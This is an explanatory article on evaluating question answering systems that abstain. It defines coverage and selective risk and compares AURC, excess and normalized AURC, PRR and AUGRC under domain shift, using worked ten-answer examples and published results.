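# Measuring question answering abstention under domain shift: risk-coverage curves, coverage at a target accuracy, AUROC and calibration error

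## How a question answering system abstains and what is counted

A question answering system takes a question, often with a passage of text to read, and returns an answer. Some systems can also abstain, which means withholding an answer that is likely to be wrong. Selective question answering is the study of such systems. It grew out of selective prediction, a branch of machine learning. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces selective prediction to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 derived rules for weighing the penalty for a mistake against the penalty for a rejection.

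Evaluators need to know both how accurate an abstaining system is and how often it answers, since a system that answers only its easiest question may be perfectly accurate but nearly useless. They commonly report one or more of four measures: the area under the risk-coverage curve, the coverage at a target accuracy, the AUROC of correctness prediction and the expected calibration error. All four can change when the questions differ from the model's training questions, though not necessarily together.

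### From a confidence score to a decision

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) describes the usual setup. A model produces its best answer to every question and attaches a confidence score, which is higher when the answer deserves more trust. Whoever runs the system picks a threshold, and the system gives the answer if the score reaches it and abstains otherwise.

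The model has therefore produced an answer even where the user sees none, so an evaluator can grade the withheld answers too. Moving the threshold then shows how the same system would have done under a stricter or looser policy. Some language models are instead trained to say "I don't know". As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, such a model normally has a single fixed answering rate, so there is no threshold to move.

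The simplest confidence score is MaxProb, the probability the model assigns to its top answer. A model that answers by selecting a span of the passage assigns a probability to every possible span, and MaxProb is the highest of these. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the maximum probability as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, but warned against reading it as the actual chance that the answer is right. Their handwritten digit classifier gave an average top probability of 91% on random noise and 86% on the digits it got wrong. The score was still useful because it tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

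Only that tendency matters for the decision to answer or abstain. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), who call the same score "softmax response" in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, note that a confidence score only has to rank answers coherently. If every score is squared, or changed in any other way that preserves their order, the same answers stay above the threshold once it is adjusted to match.

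A more elaborate source of confidence is a calibrator, a separate classifier trained to predict whether the model's answer is right. Kamath and colleagues built one that uses the lengths of the passage and answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Newer calibrators use more information. Zhang and colleagues fit a small classifier to the language model's internal activations, and Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, fine-tune a copy of the language model to evaluate the question and answer together.

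The name can be confused with calibration in the narrower sense, which means rescaling an existing score so that it can be read as a probability. Terven and colleagues tried both rescaling the original score, which left the ranking of the answers unchanged, and using a trained judge, which produced a better ranking.

### Coverage, selective risk and ten answers

Suppose a test set has n questions. Let g be 1 for a question the system answers and 0 for one on which it abstains, and let e be 1 where the model's answer is wrong and 0 where it is right. Following the definitions of Geifman and El-Yaniv:

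- coverage = (sum of g) / n, the share of test questions the system answers;
- selective risk = (sum of g × e) / (sum of g), the error rate among answered questions.

Selective accuracy is one minus selective risk. Base accuracy, written a, is the share of all n questions the model gets right when it answers all of them, so it equals selective accuracy at 100% coverage. If a system abstains on every question, its coverage is zero and its selective risk is undefined because the denominator is zero.

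A small example makes these quantities concrete. A model answers ten questions, and an evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident and marks each one right (R) or wrong (W):

| Rank by confidence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | R | R | W | R | R | R | W | R | W | W |

Six of the ten answers are right, so base accuracy is 60%. If the threshold is between the sixth and seventh answers, the system answers six questions, a coverage of 60%. It gets five of them right, so selective accuracy is 83% and selective risk is 17%. Abstaining on the other four questions removes three mistakes but also removes one right answer.

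Raising the threshold until only the top three answers remain lowers coverage to 30% and selective accuracy to 67%, or two in three. The stricter threshold rejects three right answers and keeps the one confident mistake, which is now one of three answers instead of one of six. As Lin and Dong (2026) explain in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, selective risk need not fall steadily as coverage shrinks, because a stricter threshold helps when it rejects a wrong answer but hurts when it rejects a right one.

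### Who decides that an answer is right

Every quantity above depends on how answers are marked right or wrong. The traditional rule, exact match, counts an answer as right only if it is identical to one of the reference answers after small differences of form are removed. Exact match is easy to apply and repeatable, but it rejects good answers that are phrased differently. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 outputs from their experiments and judged that exact match had wrongly rejected 40 of them. They chose the sample to cover particular kinds of case, so 40 in 150 does not estimate the overall error rate, but all the mistakes they found were correct answers marked wrong. The review upheld all 64 answers that exact match had accepted.

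Such errors matter more when they fall on confident answers. If the W at rank 3 in the example were a valid alternative phrasing, base accuracy would rise from 60% to 70%, but selective accuracy over the top six would rise from 83% to 100%. Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 confident "errors" with trivia questions as the new domain and found that 62% were valid alternative answers or slightly different stretches of the right text. With multi-step questions as the new domain, the figure was 34%. A marking rule can therefore be harsher in one domain than in another, so part of an apparent fall in accuracy may come from the marking.

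A second method, now common because language models write free-form answers, is to have another model judge the answer by comparing it with the reference. Zhang and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 300 outputs and found 91% agreement. It accepted a bad answer once and rejected a good one 25 times, so it too was overly strict. Whichever rule evaluators choose, Lin and Dong require them to fix it before setting the threshold and keep it the same through the test.

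Results also depend on which outputs are counted, because a model sometimes returns a malformed answer or declines even when told to guess. Zhang and colleagues drop any question on which one of the compared methods gives a malformed answer, reasoning that an invalid answer has no meaningful confidence. Terven and colleagues keep all questions in the denominator of coverage but assess the ranking only on usable answers. Their ranking figures are therefore based on 1,784 of 2,000 questions (89%) in the familiar dataset and 349 of 500 (70%) in the new one.

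### Questions from a new domain

Domain shift is a difference between the questions or passages a model was trained on and those it is tested on. Researchers usually treat each dataset as a domain. Datasets differ in the source of their passages (Wikipedia, news, web snippets), the style of their questions, and whether somebody wrote the question from the passage or found a passage for an existing question.

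Domain shift can greatly reduce base accuracy. Kamath and colleagues trained a model on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and it answered 81% of new SQuAD questions correctly. Its accuracy was between 40% and 48% on four other datasets and 18% on a fifth, SearchQA. They scored abstention on a mixed test set, which combines questions from the training domain with questions from a new one, because users of a real system are likely to ask both kinds.

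Detecting unfamiliar questions, or outlier detection, is a different problem from predicting errors, and Hendrycks and Gimpel already treated the two separately. The accuracies above show the difference. On such a mixture, a system that abstained on every question from outside SQuAD would discard the correct answers, which made up 40% or more of the total on most of the other datasets, and would still answer 19% of SQuAD questions wrongly. When Kamath and colleagues used an outlier detector's output as the confidence score, it did worse than plain MaxProb.

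### Questions that have no answer

A system may also have reason to abstain because the question can't be answered from the given text. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to SQuAD to make SQuAD 2.0. One asks for the name of a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, which the paragraph mentions but doesn't name. A system may wrongly answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act", which appears in the sentence that mentions the treaty.

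In SQuAD 2.0, abstaining on an unanswerable question earns full marks, so a system that always abstains scores 48.9 out of 100 on the test set. In selective question answering, an abstention counts as neither right nor wrong; it lowers coverage and is excluded from selective accuracy. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) observes that existing benchmarks give an unanswerable question the same label for every model. The R and W marks in the ten-answer example, however, belong to one model and would change with another.

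A confidence score that helps flag wrong answers can be poor at identifying unanswerable questions. Kamath and colleagues tested this on SQuAD 2.0 by treating low confidence as a prediction that the question was unanswerable. MaxProb scored 53.1 and the calibrator 54.0, barely above the 48.9 of a trivial baseline. Training the answering model on unanswerable questions also hardly changed how well it abstained under domain shift. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) similarly reports that, in five newer language models, telling answerable from unanswerable questions required a different signal from the one that flags wrong answers.

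Work on language models often uses "abstention" for both problems. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes abstaining because of the query, because of the limits of the model's knowledge, and because of human values such as safety. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) mainly covers the first, including false premises, missing context and other defects in a question. Its main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstains. High recall on these questions gives no information about selective accuracy on answerable ones. The measures of selective question answering concern how likely the model is to be wrong.

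### Answering well and ranking well

Abstention is hard to measure mainly because a score for the whole system mixes the ability to get questions right with the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues call these answering ability and distinguishing ability.

Suppose a second model's ten answers, sorted by confidence, are R R R R W W W W W W. Its base accuracy is only 40%, but it ranks every right answer above every wrong one. At 60% coverage, it gets four of six answers right, or 67%, compared with 83% for the model in the example. The first model is the better choice for a user who wants six answers, but it does not have the better confidence score.

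In experiments on questions about images, *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022) found that more accurate models generally had a better trade-off between risk and coverage, but a more accurate model did not always answer more questions when the permitted error rate was low.

Scores that ignore coverage make models harder to compare. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first looks better if we count wrong answers as a share of all questions (0.05% against 8%), but the second looks better if we count right answers (about 5% against 72%). Neither count shows which model abstains better, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

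A new domain usually worsens both a model's answers and its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Terven and colleagues set a filter on Qwen3-14B, an open language model, to release an answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded 65%. They fitted that estimate on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where the filter answered 40% of questions and 77% of the released answers were right. On NQ-Open, which consists of questions people typed into a search engine, the same filter answered 21% of questions and only 37% of the released answers were right. The model made more mistakes on NQ-Open. Under a prompt that allowed it to decline, its error rate among the answers it gave rose from 43% to 74%. Its confidence also ranked answers less well, as the chance that a random right answer scored higher than a random wrong one fell from 0.78 to 0.65. The estimated probabilities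 were also far too high for the new questions, so the filter released many answers whose real chance of being right was below 65%. The fall in selective accuracy from 77% to 37% reflects all of these changes and doesn't show how much each contributed.

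## The risk-coverage curve and the area under it

Each threshold gives one coverage and one selective risk, and a system that does well at one threshold may do badly at another. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, with one point for each threshold. At the right-hand end of the curve, the system answers every question, so selective risk equals one minus base accuracy.

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, drew such a curve for an image classifier, using MaxProb as the confidence score. The classifier got about 29% of images wrong at full coverage and about 6% wrong when it answered only the half with the highest confidence scores. They proposed scoring the confidence ranking with a single number, the area under the curve (AURC).

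### Computing the area

Sort the n answers from most to least confident, and let R_k be the error rate among the top k. Then:

AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + ... + R_n) / n, where R_k = (errors among the k most confident answers) / k.

The area is therefore a plain average of selective risks, and lower is better. For the ten-answer example:

| Answers given | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
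| Mark of the last one | R | R | W | R | R | R | W | R | W | W |
| Errors so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Selective risk | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.286 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.400 |

The ten risks add up to 2.219, so the area is 0.222. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets this area as an estimate of the expected selective risk when someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random.

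If the confidence scores carried no information, the top k answers would be a random sample of all the answers. Their expected error rate would be 1 − a for every k, where a is the base accuracy. The area under the curve is the average of these error rates, so its expected value would also be 1 − a, or 0.4 in the example.

Base accuracy also limits how small the area can get. The less accurate model from the previous section, with marks R R R R W W W W W W, orders its answers perfectly but still has an area of 0.262, worse than 0.222. The next section covers excess AURC, which is meant to remove this dependence.

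Published results show the same mixture. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two language models, Qwen and Jais, on two sets of medical questions, one in English and one in Arabic. It used the gap between the model's two most probable answers as the confidence score.

| Model and language | Risk at 100% coverage | Risk at 60% | Risk at 20% | AURC |
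|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 0.439 | 0.308 | 0.098 | 0.249 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 0.570 | 0.493 | 0.354 | 0.440 |
| Jais, English | 0.631 | 0.590 | 0.448 | 0.529 |
| Jais, Arabic | 0.692 | 0.658 | 0.543 | 0.616 |

The first column is also the area under random ordering. Ranking by confidence reduces that area only from 0.692 to 0.616 for Jais in Arabic, but from 0.439 to 0.249 for Qwen in English. Qwen's area in Arabic is 0.440, almost the same as the 0.439 it would get in English with random confidence. An area of about 0.44 can therefore result from ranking less accurate answers usefully or from ranking more accurate answers at random.

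Areas from different papers may not be comparable, because papers calculate them differently. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the coverage range from 1/n to 1, which gives slightly larger values than the undivided integral. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) starts at 10% coverage and integrates accuracy instead of error, so a larger area is better.

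Tied scores also need a rule. If a model gave all ten answers in the example the same confidence, the area could be anything from 0.113 to 0.738, depending on their order in the file. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which concerns image classification, uses the expected risk under a random order within each tied group. Here that would give 0.4. Ties are common when language models report confidence in coarse steps. Cacioli, for example, had only four confidence levels for 524 questions per model.

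### What one error costs

The formula averages over coverages, but it can be rearranged to give the cost of each error. A wrong answer at rank i is among the top k for every k from i to n, and each time it adds 1/k to the selective risk. Its total cost is:

w_i = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + ... + 1/n).

With ten answers the costs are:

| Rank of the error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
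| Cost | 0.293 | 0.193 | 0.143 | 0.110 | 0.085 | 0.065 | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.010 |

In the example, an error at rank 1 would add 29 times as much to the area as an error at rank 10. The actual errors, at ranks 3, 7, 9 and 10, add 0.143, 0.048, 0.021 and 0.010, which gives the same total of 0.222. The error at rank 3 accounts for nearly two-thirds of the area.

For a large test set, w_i is roughly (1/n) × ln(n/i). In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derive the exact counterpart for unlimited data. The area is then the average error with each answer weighted by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of answers whose confidence is no higher than that answer's. The weight is 0.69 at the median and 4.6 at the 99th percentile. The weights average exactly one, which explains the result for random ordering,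 where errors fall evenly across the ranks and the weighting leaves the average error unchanged.

Integrating this formula shows that the most confident tenth of the answers carries 33% of the total weight and the least confident tenth carries 0.5%. Relative to the average weight, the top weight grows without limit as the number of answers increases. It is 2.9 times the average with ten answers and 9.8 times with 10,000.

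### Why curves rise at low coverage

Many risk-coverage curves have a jagged left end, where selective risk rises sharply as coverage shrinks. This is partly because the risk there is averaged over few answers, so each one moves the curve a long way. When the system adds its kth answer, a wrong one raises selective risk by (1 − R)/k and a right one lowers it by R/k, where R is the risk before the addition. If the most confident answer is wrong, the curve starts at 100% and falls to 1% only after 99 right answers in a row.

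Risk can also rise as coverage falls because the confidence score is systematically misleading. Cacioli asked 20 language models, after each answer, whether they would keep or withdraw it and whether they would bet on it. Most gave useful replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of all questions and 98.7% of the 30% it was most confident about, while GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 92.4% to 96.8%. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 85.3% at full coverage to 55.1% at 30% coverage and 11.3% at 10%.

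A tenth of 524 questions is about 52 answers, so one or two unlucky errors can't explain the fall. DeepSeek-R1 kept 18% of its answers, and only a quarter of those were right, while 98.6% of the withdrawn ones were right. Reversing its scores would have ranked its answers very well. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a flat curve. Its kept and withdrawn answers were both about 94% accurate, as they would be under random ordering.

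### When two curves cross

If one system's curve lies below another's at every coverage, that system has the smaller area under its curve, and every user should prefer it whatever coverage they want. If the curves cross, the better system depends on the coverage. Suppose systems P and Q each answer ten questions. Sorted by confidence, with R for right and W for wrong, P's marks are W R R R R R R R W W and Q's are R R R W R W W W R R.

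| Coverage | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of P | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.324 |
| Risk of Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.256 |

Q has the better area under the curve, but the area alone can't show which system is better for each user. Q is better for someone who wants only the three safest answers, because it gets them all right. Someone who wants eight questions answered should choose P, which makes one mistake where Q makes four.

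*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) makes the general argument about the ROC curve, a related plot for yes-or-no classifiers. A user with known costs operates at one point on the curve, so the rest of the curve is irrelevant to them, and when two curves cross, the larger area doesn't show which classifier is better for that user. The same reasoning applies directly to risk-coverage curves.

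*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), which studies selective prediction for rare diseases, reports a conflict of this sort. In one of its tests, one confidence score did better on a whole-curve measure, but another did better by 8.2 percentage points at the chosen operating point. The test had too little data to confirm that gap or rule it out, so it doesn't show which score was better.

### The objection of Traub and colleagues

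P has a worse area than Q even though it is better at both of the abilities that the area is supposed to combine. It is more accurate, with 70% of its answers right against 60% for Q. It is also better at telling right answers from wrong ones in the usual pairwise sense. The probability that a random right answer outranks a random wrong one is 0.67 for P and 0.63 for Q.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, treat this as a defect in AURC. They require a measure to improve whenever either accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays fixed. To show that AURC fails this requirement, they compare three confidence rankings of 20 predictions. The first has an error near the top. The second has the same accuracy and AUROC but a better AURC. The third also has a better AURC than the first, even though its accuracy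 and AUROC are both lower.

They argue that selective risk was designed for a single threshold. It divides the number of wrong answers by the number of answers given, which is correct when a user wants to know how often the system's answers are wrong. But averaging it over all thresholds gives too much weight to high-confidence errors, which are counted repeatedly, including at thresholds where the system answers very few questions. They propose AUGRC, which divides by the total number of questions instead.

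The problem also arises with real data. Traub and colleagues compared two methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. DeepGamblers trains the classifier with an extra output for abstaining. The other method runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and measures how uncertain the combined prediction is. DeepGamblers was better in both accuracy and ranking, but the other method had the better AURC.

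A few images determined the result. Four of DeepGamblers' 446 errors were among its most confident 27% of predictions, and each produced a visible peak in the curve. Traub and colleagues examined the most confident errors of both methods and found images that were highly ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

The weights explain how so few images can matter. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so an error at rank 1 adds about 0.00098 to the area. If a perfect ranking put all 446 errors at the bottom, together they would add about 0.00101. One bad label at rank 1 can therefore add about as much to the area as all the classifier's other errors combined.

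### What can be said for the heavy weight

The objection depends on what counts as a better ranking. AUROC weights every misordered pair equally, so P's confident mistake counts as seven misordered pairs, one for each right answer below it. AURC penalizes the same mistake more heavily because it ranks so high. Clear improvements always lower AURC, whether they correct a wrong answer or move an error below a right one. So a system with higher accuracy and AUROC, such as P, can have a worse AURC only if some of its errors rank higher than the other system's while others rank lower or are missing.

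In practice, errors among the most confident answers also matter most to a cautious user, who sets a high threshold and sees only those answers. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) make this argument in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* for software that screens Android apps and refers doubtful ones to an analyst, because nobody checks a confident error. They chose excess AURC over AUGRC partly because AUGRC gives less weight to low coverage, though the two metrics ranked methods very similarly in their tests, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

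This argument justifies giving confident errors extra weight, but not the amount AURC gives them. With 10,000 answers, over half of what an error at rank 1 adds to the AURC comes from coverages below 1%, and about three-quarters comes from coverages below 10%. Few people would run a question answering system that abstains on 90% of questions, let alone 99%. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, that AURC gives extremely large weights to the most confident examples, whose relative order usually means little.

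A simple fix is to average only over coverages that somebody might use. If the average starts at 10% coverage, an error on the most confident answer gets about 2.6 times the average weight, however large the test set. Evaluators have to defend whatever starting point they choose, including zero.

The weight also doesn't reflect how much harm an error does. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, contrast a wrong medication dose with a mistake in a practice algebra problem. If two systems make their errors at the same ranks, they have the same AURC even if one system's errors are dangerous and the other's are trivial. A cautious user probably cares about both confidence and consequences, but the area accounts only for confidence.

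### Wrong marks on confident answers

This weighting is a particular problem in question answering, where markers often reject good answers. Good answers tend to have high confidence, so wrongful rejections tend to fall where they affect the area most. In the ten-answer example, suppose the W at rank 3 is really a valid alternative phrasing. Correcting it lowers the area from 0.222 to 0.079, whereas correcting the W at rank 10 instead lowers it only to 0.212. Either correction raises base accuracy to 70%.

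The error analysis by Kamath and colleagues suggests that such cases are common. They drew their samples of 100 confident errors from the 1,000 on which the calibrator was most overconfident. With trivia questions, 62% of the sampled answers were acceptable. If that share held throughout the 1,000, the true selective risk would be 38% of the measured risk over the part of the curve where the system has made no other errors. With multi-step questions, 34% were acceptable, so the true risk would be 66% of the measured risk. A difference between the left ends of the two curves would then partly reflect how strictly exact match treats each dataset.

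Wrong marks can also distort a comparison between two confidence scores that rank the same answers from the same model. Suppose base accuracy is 60% and the marker rejects 5% of the right answers, regardless of confidence. Under random ordering, the area rises from 0.400 to 0.430. Under a perfect ordering, it rises from 0.094 to 0.139, an increase of nearly half. The increase is larger under the perfect ordering because the right answers, including the rejected ones, come first, where each error adds more to the area.

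A few answers can noticeably change the area under the curve, even in a large test. Kamath and colleagues used 8,000 questions per test set and reported average areas, multiplied by 100, of 20.54 for MaxProb and 18.47 for the calibrator trained on both familiar and new questions. On that scale, marking the ten most confident answers wrong when they were correct would add 0.95, almost half the gap between the two methods. A difference of one point could therefore depend on very few answers. Marking errors don't necessarily explain the gap in this study, because the same marks were used for both methods and both may have ranked the affected answers highly.

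A better judge than exact match would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the reference answers can also be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, were repeated in later benchmarks built from them. Such mistakes matter more as models improve. If a model is right on 98% of questions and the answer key wrongly rejects 1% of its right answers, about a third of its recorded errors are actually right answers, and many of them will rank near the top by confidence.

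Evaluators can check for this by reading the most confident recorded errors and recomputing the area without the bad marks. This takes far less work than re-marking the whole test set, because the same few answers dominate the area. Evaluators need to repeat the check for every method they compare, since each has its own confident errors.

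## Areas corrected for base accuracy

If a question answering model's AURC rises when it is moved to a new domain, its answers may have got worse, its confidence score may rank them less well, or both. Excess AURC, normalized AURC and the prediction-rejection ratio are meant to isolate the ranking by comparing the area with the best possible area for the same answers. AUGRC measures accuracy and ranking together, as AURC does, but gives less weight to confident errors.

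### The area of a perfect ranking

The oracle ordering puts every right answer above every wrong one. As long as coverage c is no higher than base accuracy a, the system gives only right answers and selective risk is zero. Beyond that point every further answer is wrong. Wrong answers then make up a share c − a of all questions, so selective risk is (c − a)/c, or 1 − a/c. Averaging over all coverages gives the oracle area:

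oracle AURC = ∫ (1 − a/c) dc, from c = a to c = 1, = (1 − a) + a ln(a).

| Base accuracy | Area of the oracle ordering | Area of a random ordering | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 60% | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 40% | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

A fall in base accuracy raises the area under the risk-coverage curve even if the confidence score ranks answers perfectly. For example, a perfect ranking at 40% accuracy has a higher (worse) area than a random ranking at 80%.

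The effect is extreme for very inaccurate models. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) tested models that identify molecules from mass spectra. One ranked the right molecule first for only 13% of the spectra. By the formula, that model would have an area of about 0.60 even with a perfect confidence score.

The formula assumes a large test set. For 10,000 images, Geifman and colleagues got 0.04802 by adding up the individual risks and 0.04800 from the integral. The gap is larger with only ten answers. In the ten-answer example, the oracle ordering puts the four errors at ranks 7 to 10, so the exact area is (1/7 + 2/8 + 3/9 + 4/10)/10 = 0.113, while the formula gives 0.094. The calculations below use the exact sum for small examples.

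### Excess AURC

Geifman and colleagues proposed subtracting the oracle area:

excess AURC = AURC − oracle AURC.

A perfect ranking then scores zero whatever the base accuracy. The ten-answer example has an AURC of 0.222, and a perfect ranking of the same answers has 0.113, so the excess is 0.222 − 0.113 = 0.109. Geifman and colleagues wanted a measure that allows meaningful comparisons across problems, which AURC does not.

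Subtracting the optimal area gives a perfect ordering a score of 0 at any accuracy, but a random ordering's score still depends on accuracy. A random ordering has an expected area of 1 − a, so its expected excess is (1 − a) − [(1 − a) + a ln(a)] = −a ln(a), shown in the last column of the table above. This is 0.18 at 80% accuracy and 0.37 at 40%. If a model has 80% accuracy in the familiar domain, 40% in the new one, and an excess AURC of 0.18 in both, its confidence ranks answers no better than chance in the familiar domain but removes about half of the avoidable area in the new one.

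Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, object that excess AURC is still highly sensitive to the error rate, citing earlier work on image classifiers that found this and recommended AUROC instead. Cattelan and Silva didn't want to switch because AUROC and AURC can rank two confidence scores differently, so tuning a score to maximize AUROC may worsen its risk-coverage curve.

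### Normalized AURC and the prediction-rejection ratio

Their alternative divides the excess by the excess of a random ordering:

normalized AURC = (AURC − oracle AURC) / ((1 − a) − oracle AURC).

A perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one averages 1, at any base accuracy. In the ten-answer example, the score is 0.109/(0.400 − 0.113) = 0.38. Jürgens and colleagues call the same quantity "relative AURC".

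Researchers who work on language models often report the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), for which higher is better. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of uncertainty in language models, define it as

PRR = (AURC − random AURC) / (oracle AURC − random AURC).

Multiplying the numerator and denominator by −1 gives PRR = (random − AURC)/(random − oracle), the share of the avoidable area that the ranking removes. Normalized AURC is the share that remains, so PRR = 1 − normalized AURC. The ten-answer example has a PRR of 0.62.

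Since the oracle area depends only on a, a reader can work out both corrections from any paper that gives AURC and base accuracy. The study of medical questions in the previous section gives both. Applying the large-sample formula to its results gives:

| Model and language | Base accuracy | AURC | Excess AURC | Normalized AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 0.249 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
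| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 0.440 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Jais, English | 37% | 0.529 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 0.616 | 0.29 | 0.79 |

The normalized value of 0.64 shows that Qwen's confidence in Arabic was still some way from random, though less useful than in English, where the value was 0.41.

Normalized AURC gets worse down the table as base accuracy falls. Cattelan and Silva saw a similar pattern in 84 image classifiers. After they tuned each classifier's confidence score, the more accurate classifiers tended to have a better normalized AURC. They then tested the classifiers on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test images. Normalized AURC got worse for every classifier, which they attribute to the fall in accuracy.

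More accurate models may have confidence scores that better separate right answers from wrong ones. Normalized AURC may also depend on accuracy, because normalization fixes the scores of perfect and random rankings but doesn't guarantee that a value in between, such as 0.4, means the same thing at every accuracy. These results can't distinguish the two explanations, so a worse normalized AURC in a new domain isn't enough to show that the confidence score has deteriorated.

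Another objection, from Traub and colleagues, is that normalized AURC keeps the heavy weight on confident errors, because for a given set of answers it is a linear function of AURC. For example, System P from the previous section has a better-than-chance AUROC, but its normalized AURC is 1.10, worse than a random ordering, because its most confident answer is wrong.

### AUGRC

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalized risk, which is the number of questions the system answers incorrectly divided by the total number of questions, including those on which it abstains. AUGRC is the average of generalized risk over all coverages.

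In the ten-answer example, the running count of errors is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4. Dividing each count by the ten questions and averaging gives 15/100, or 0.15. An error adds more to this area the higher it ranks, but the amount falls in equal steps from one rank to the next. On a large test set, an error at the top rank adds only about twice as much as the average error, while under AURC this ratio grows without limit as the test set grows.

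Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the average rate of undetected errors. If a coverage and a question are both picked at random, AUGRC is the chance that the system answers the question incorrectly. This differs from the chance that an answer the user sees is wrong, because questions on which the system abstains count as safe. At a single threshold, a system could lower its generalized risk simply by answering fewer questions. Averaging over all coverages removes that advantage, because every system is scored at the same answering rates.

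AUGRC lies between 0 and 0.5 and depends on only two quantities, base accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

Traub and colleagues derive this by rearranging an integral, but there is a shorter route. Picking a coverage at random amounts to picking a random question and using its confidence as the threshold. AUGRC is then the probability that a random question X has a wrong answer whose confidence is at least that of another random question Y. There are two ways for this to happen:

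- X and Y both have wrong answers, which has probability (1 − a)². Each is equally likely to rank higher, so this case contributes (1 − a)²/2.
- X has a wrong answer and Y a right one, which has probability a(1 − a). The wrong answer ranks higher with probability 1 − AUROC, so this case contributes (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a).

AUGRC is half the probability that two random answers are both wrong, or that one is wrong and outranks a right one. The half is needed because either answer could be the wrong one that ranks higher. Traub and colleagues also interpret AUGRC as this probability, but they leave out the half.

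In the ten-answer example, right answers outrank wrong ones in 19 of 24 pairs, so AUROC is 0.79. The formula gives an area of 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13, while counting gives 0.15. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) explains the difference. Joining the points of the curve with straight lines gives exactly the lower value, and counting adds the error rate divided by 2n, here 0.4/20 = 0.02. With 10,000 questions, the difference would be 0.00002. Kuboyama notes that the choice of method can still change which system wins a close comparison, so evaluators should use one convention throughout.

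The formula also shows that raising either accuracy or AUROC while the other stays fixed always lowers AUGRC, so AUGRC meets the requirement that AURC fails. The table compares the ten-answer example with systems P and Q from the previous section, using the straight-line version of AUGRC.

| | Ten-answer example | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
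| AURC | 0.222 | 0.324 | 0.256 |
| Excess AURC | 0.109 | 0.259 | 0.143 |
| Normalized AURC | 0.38 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| PRR | 0.62 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| AUGRC | 0.130 | 0.115 | 0.170 |

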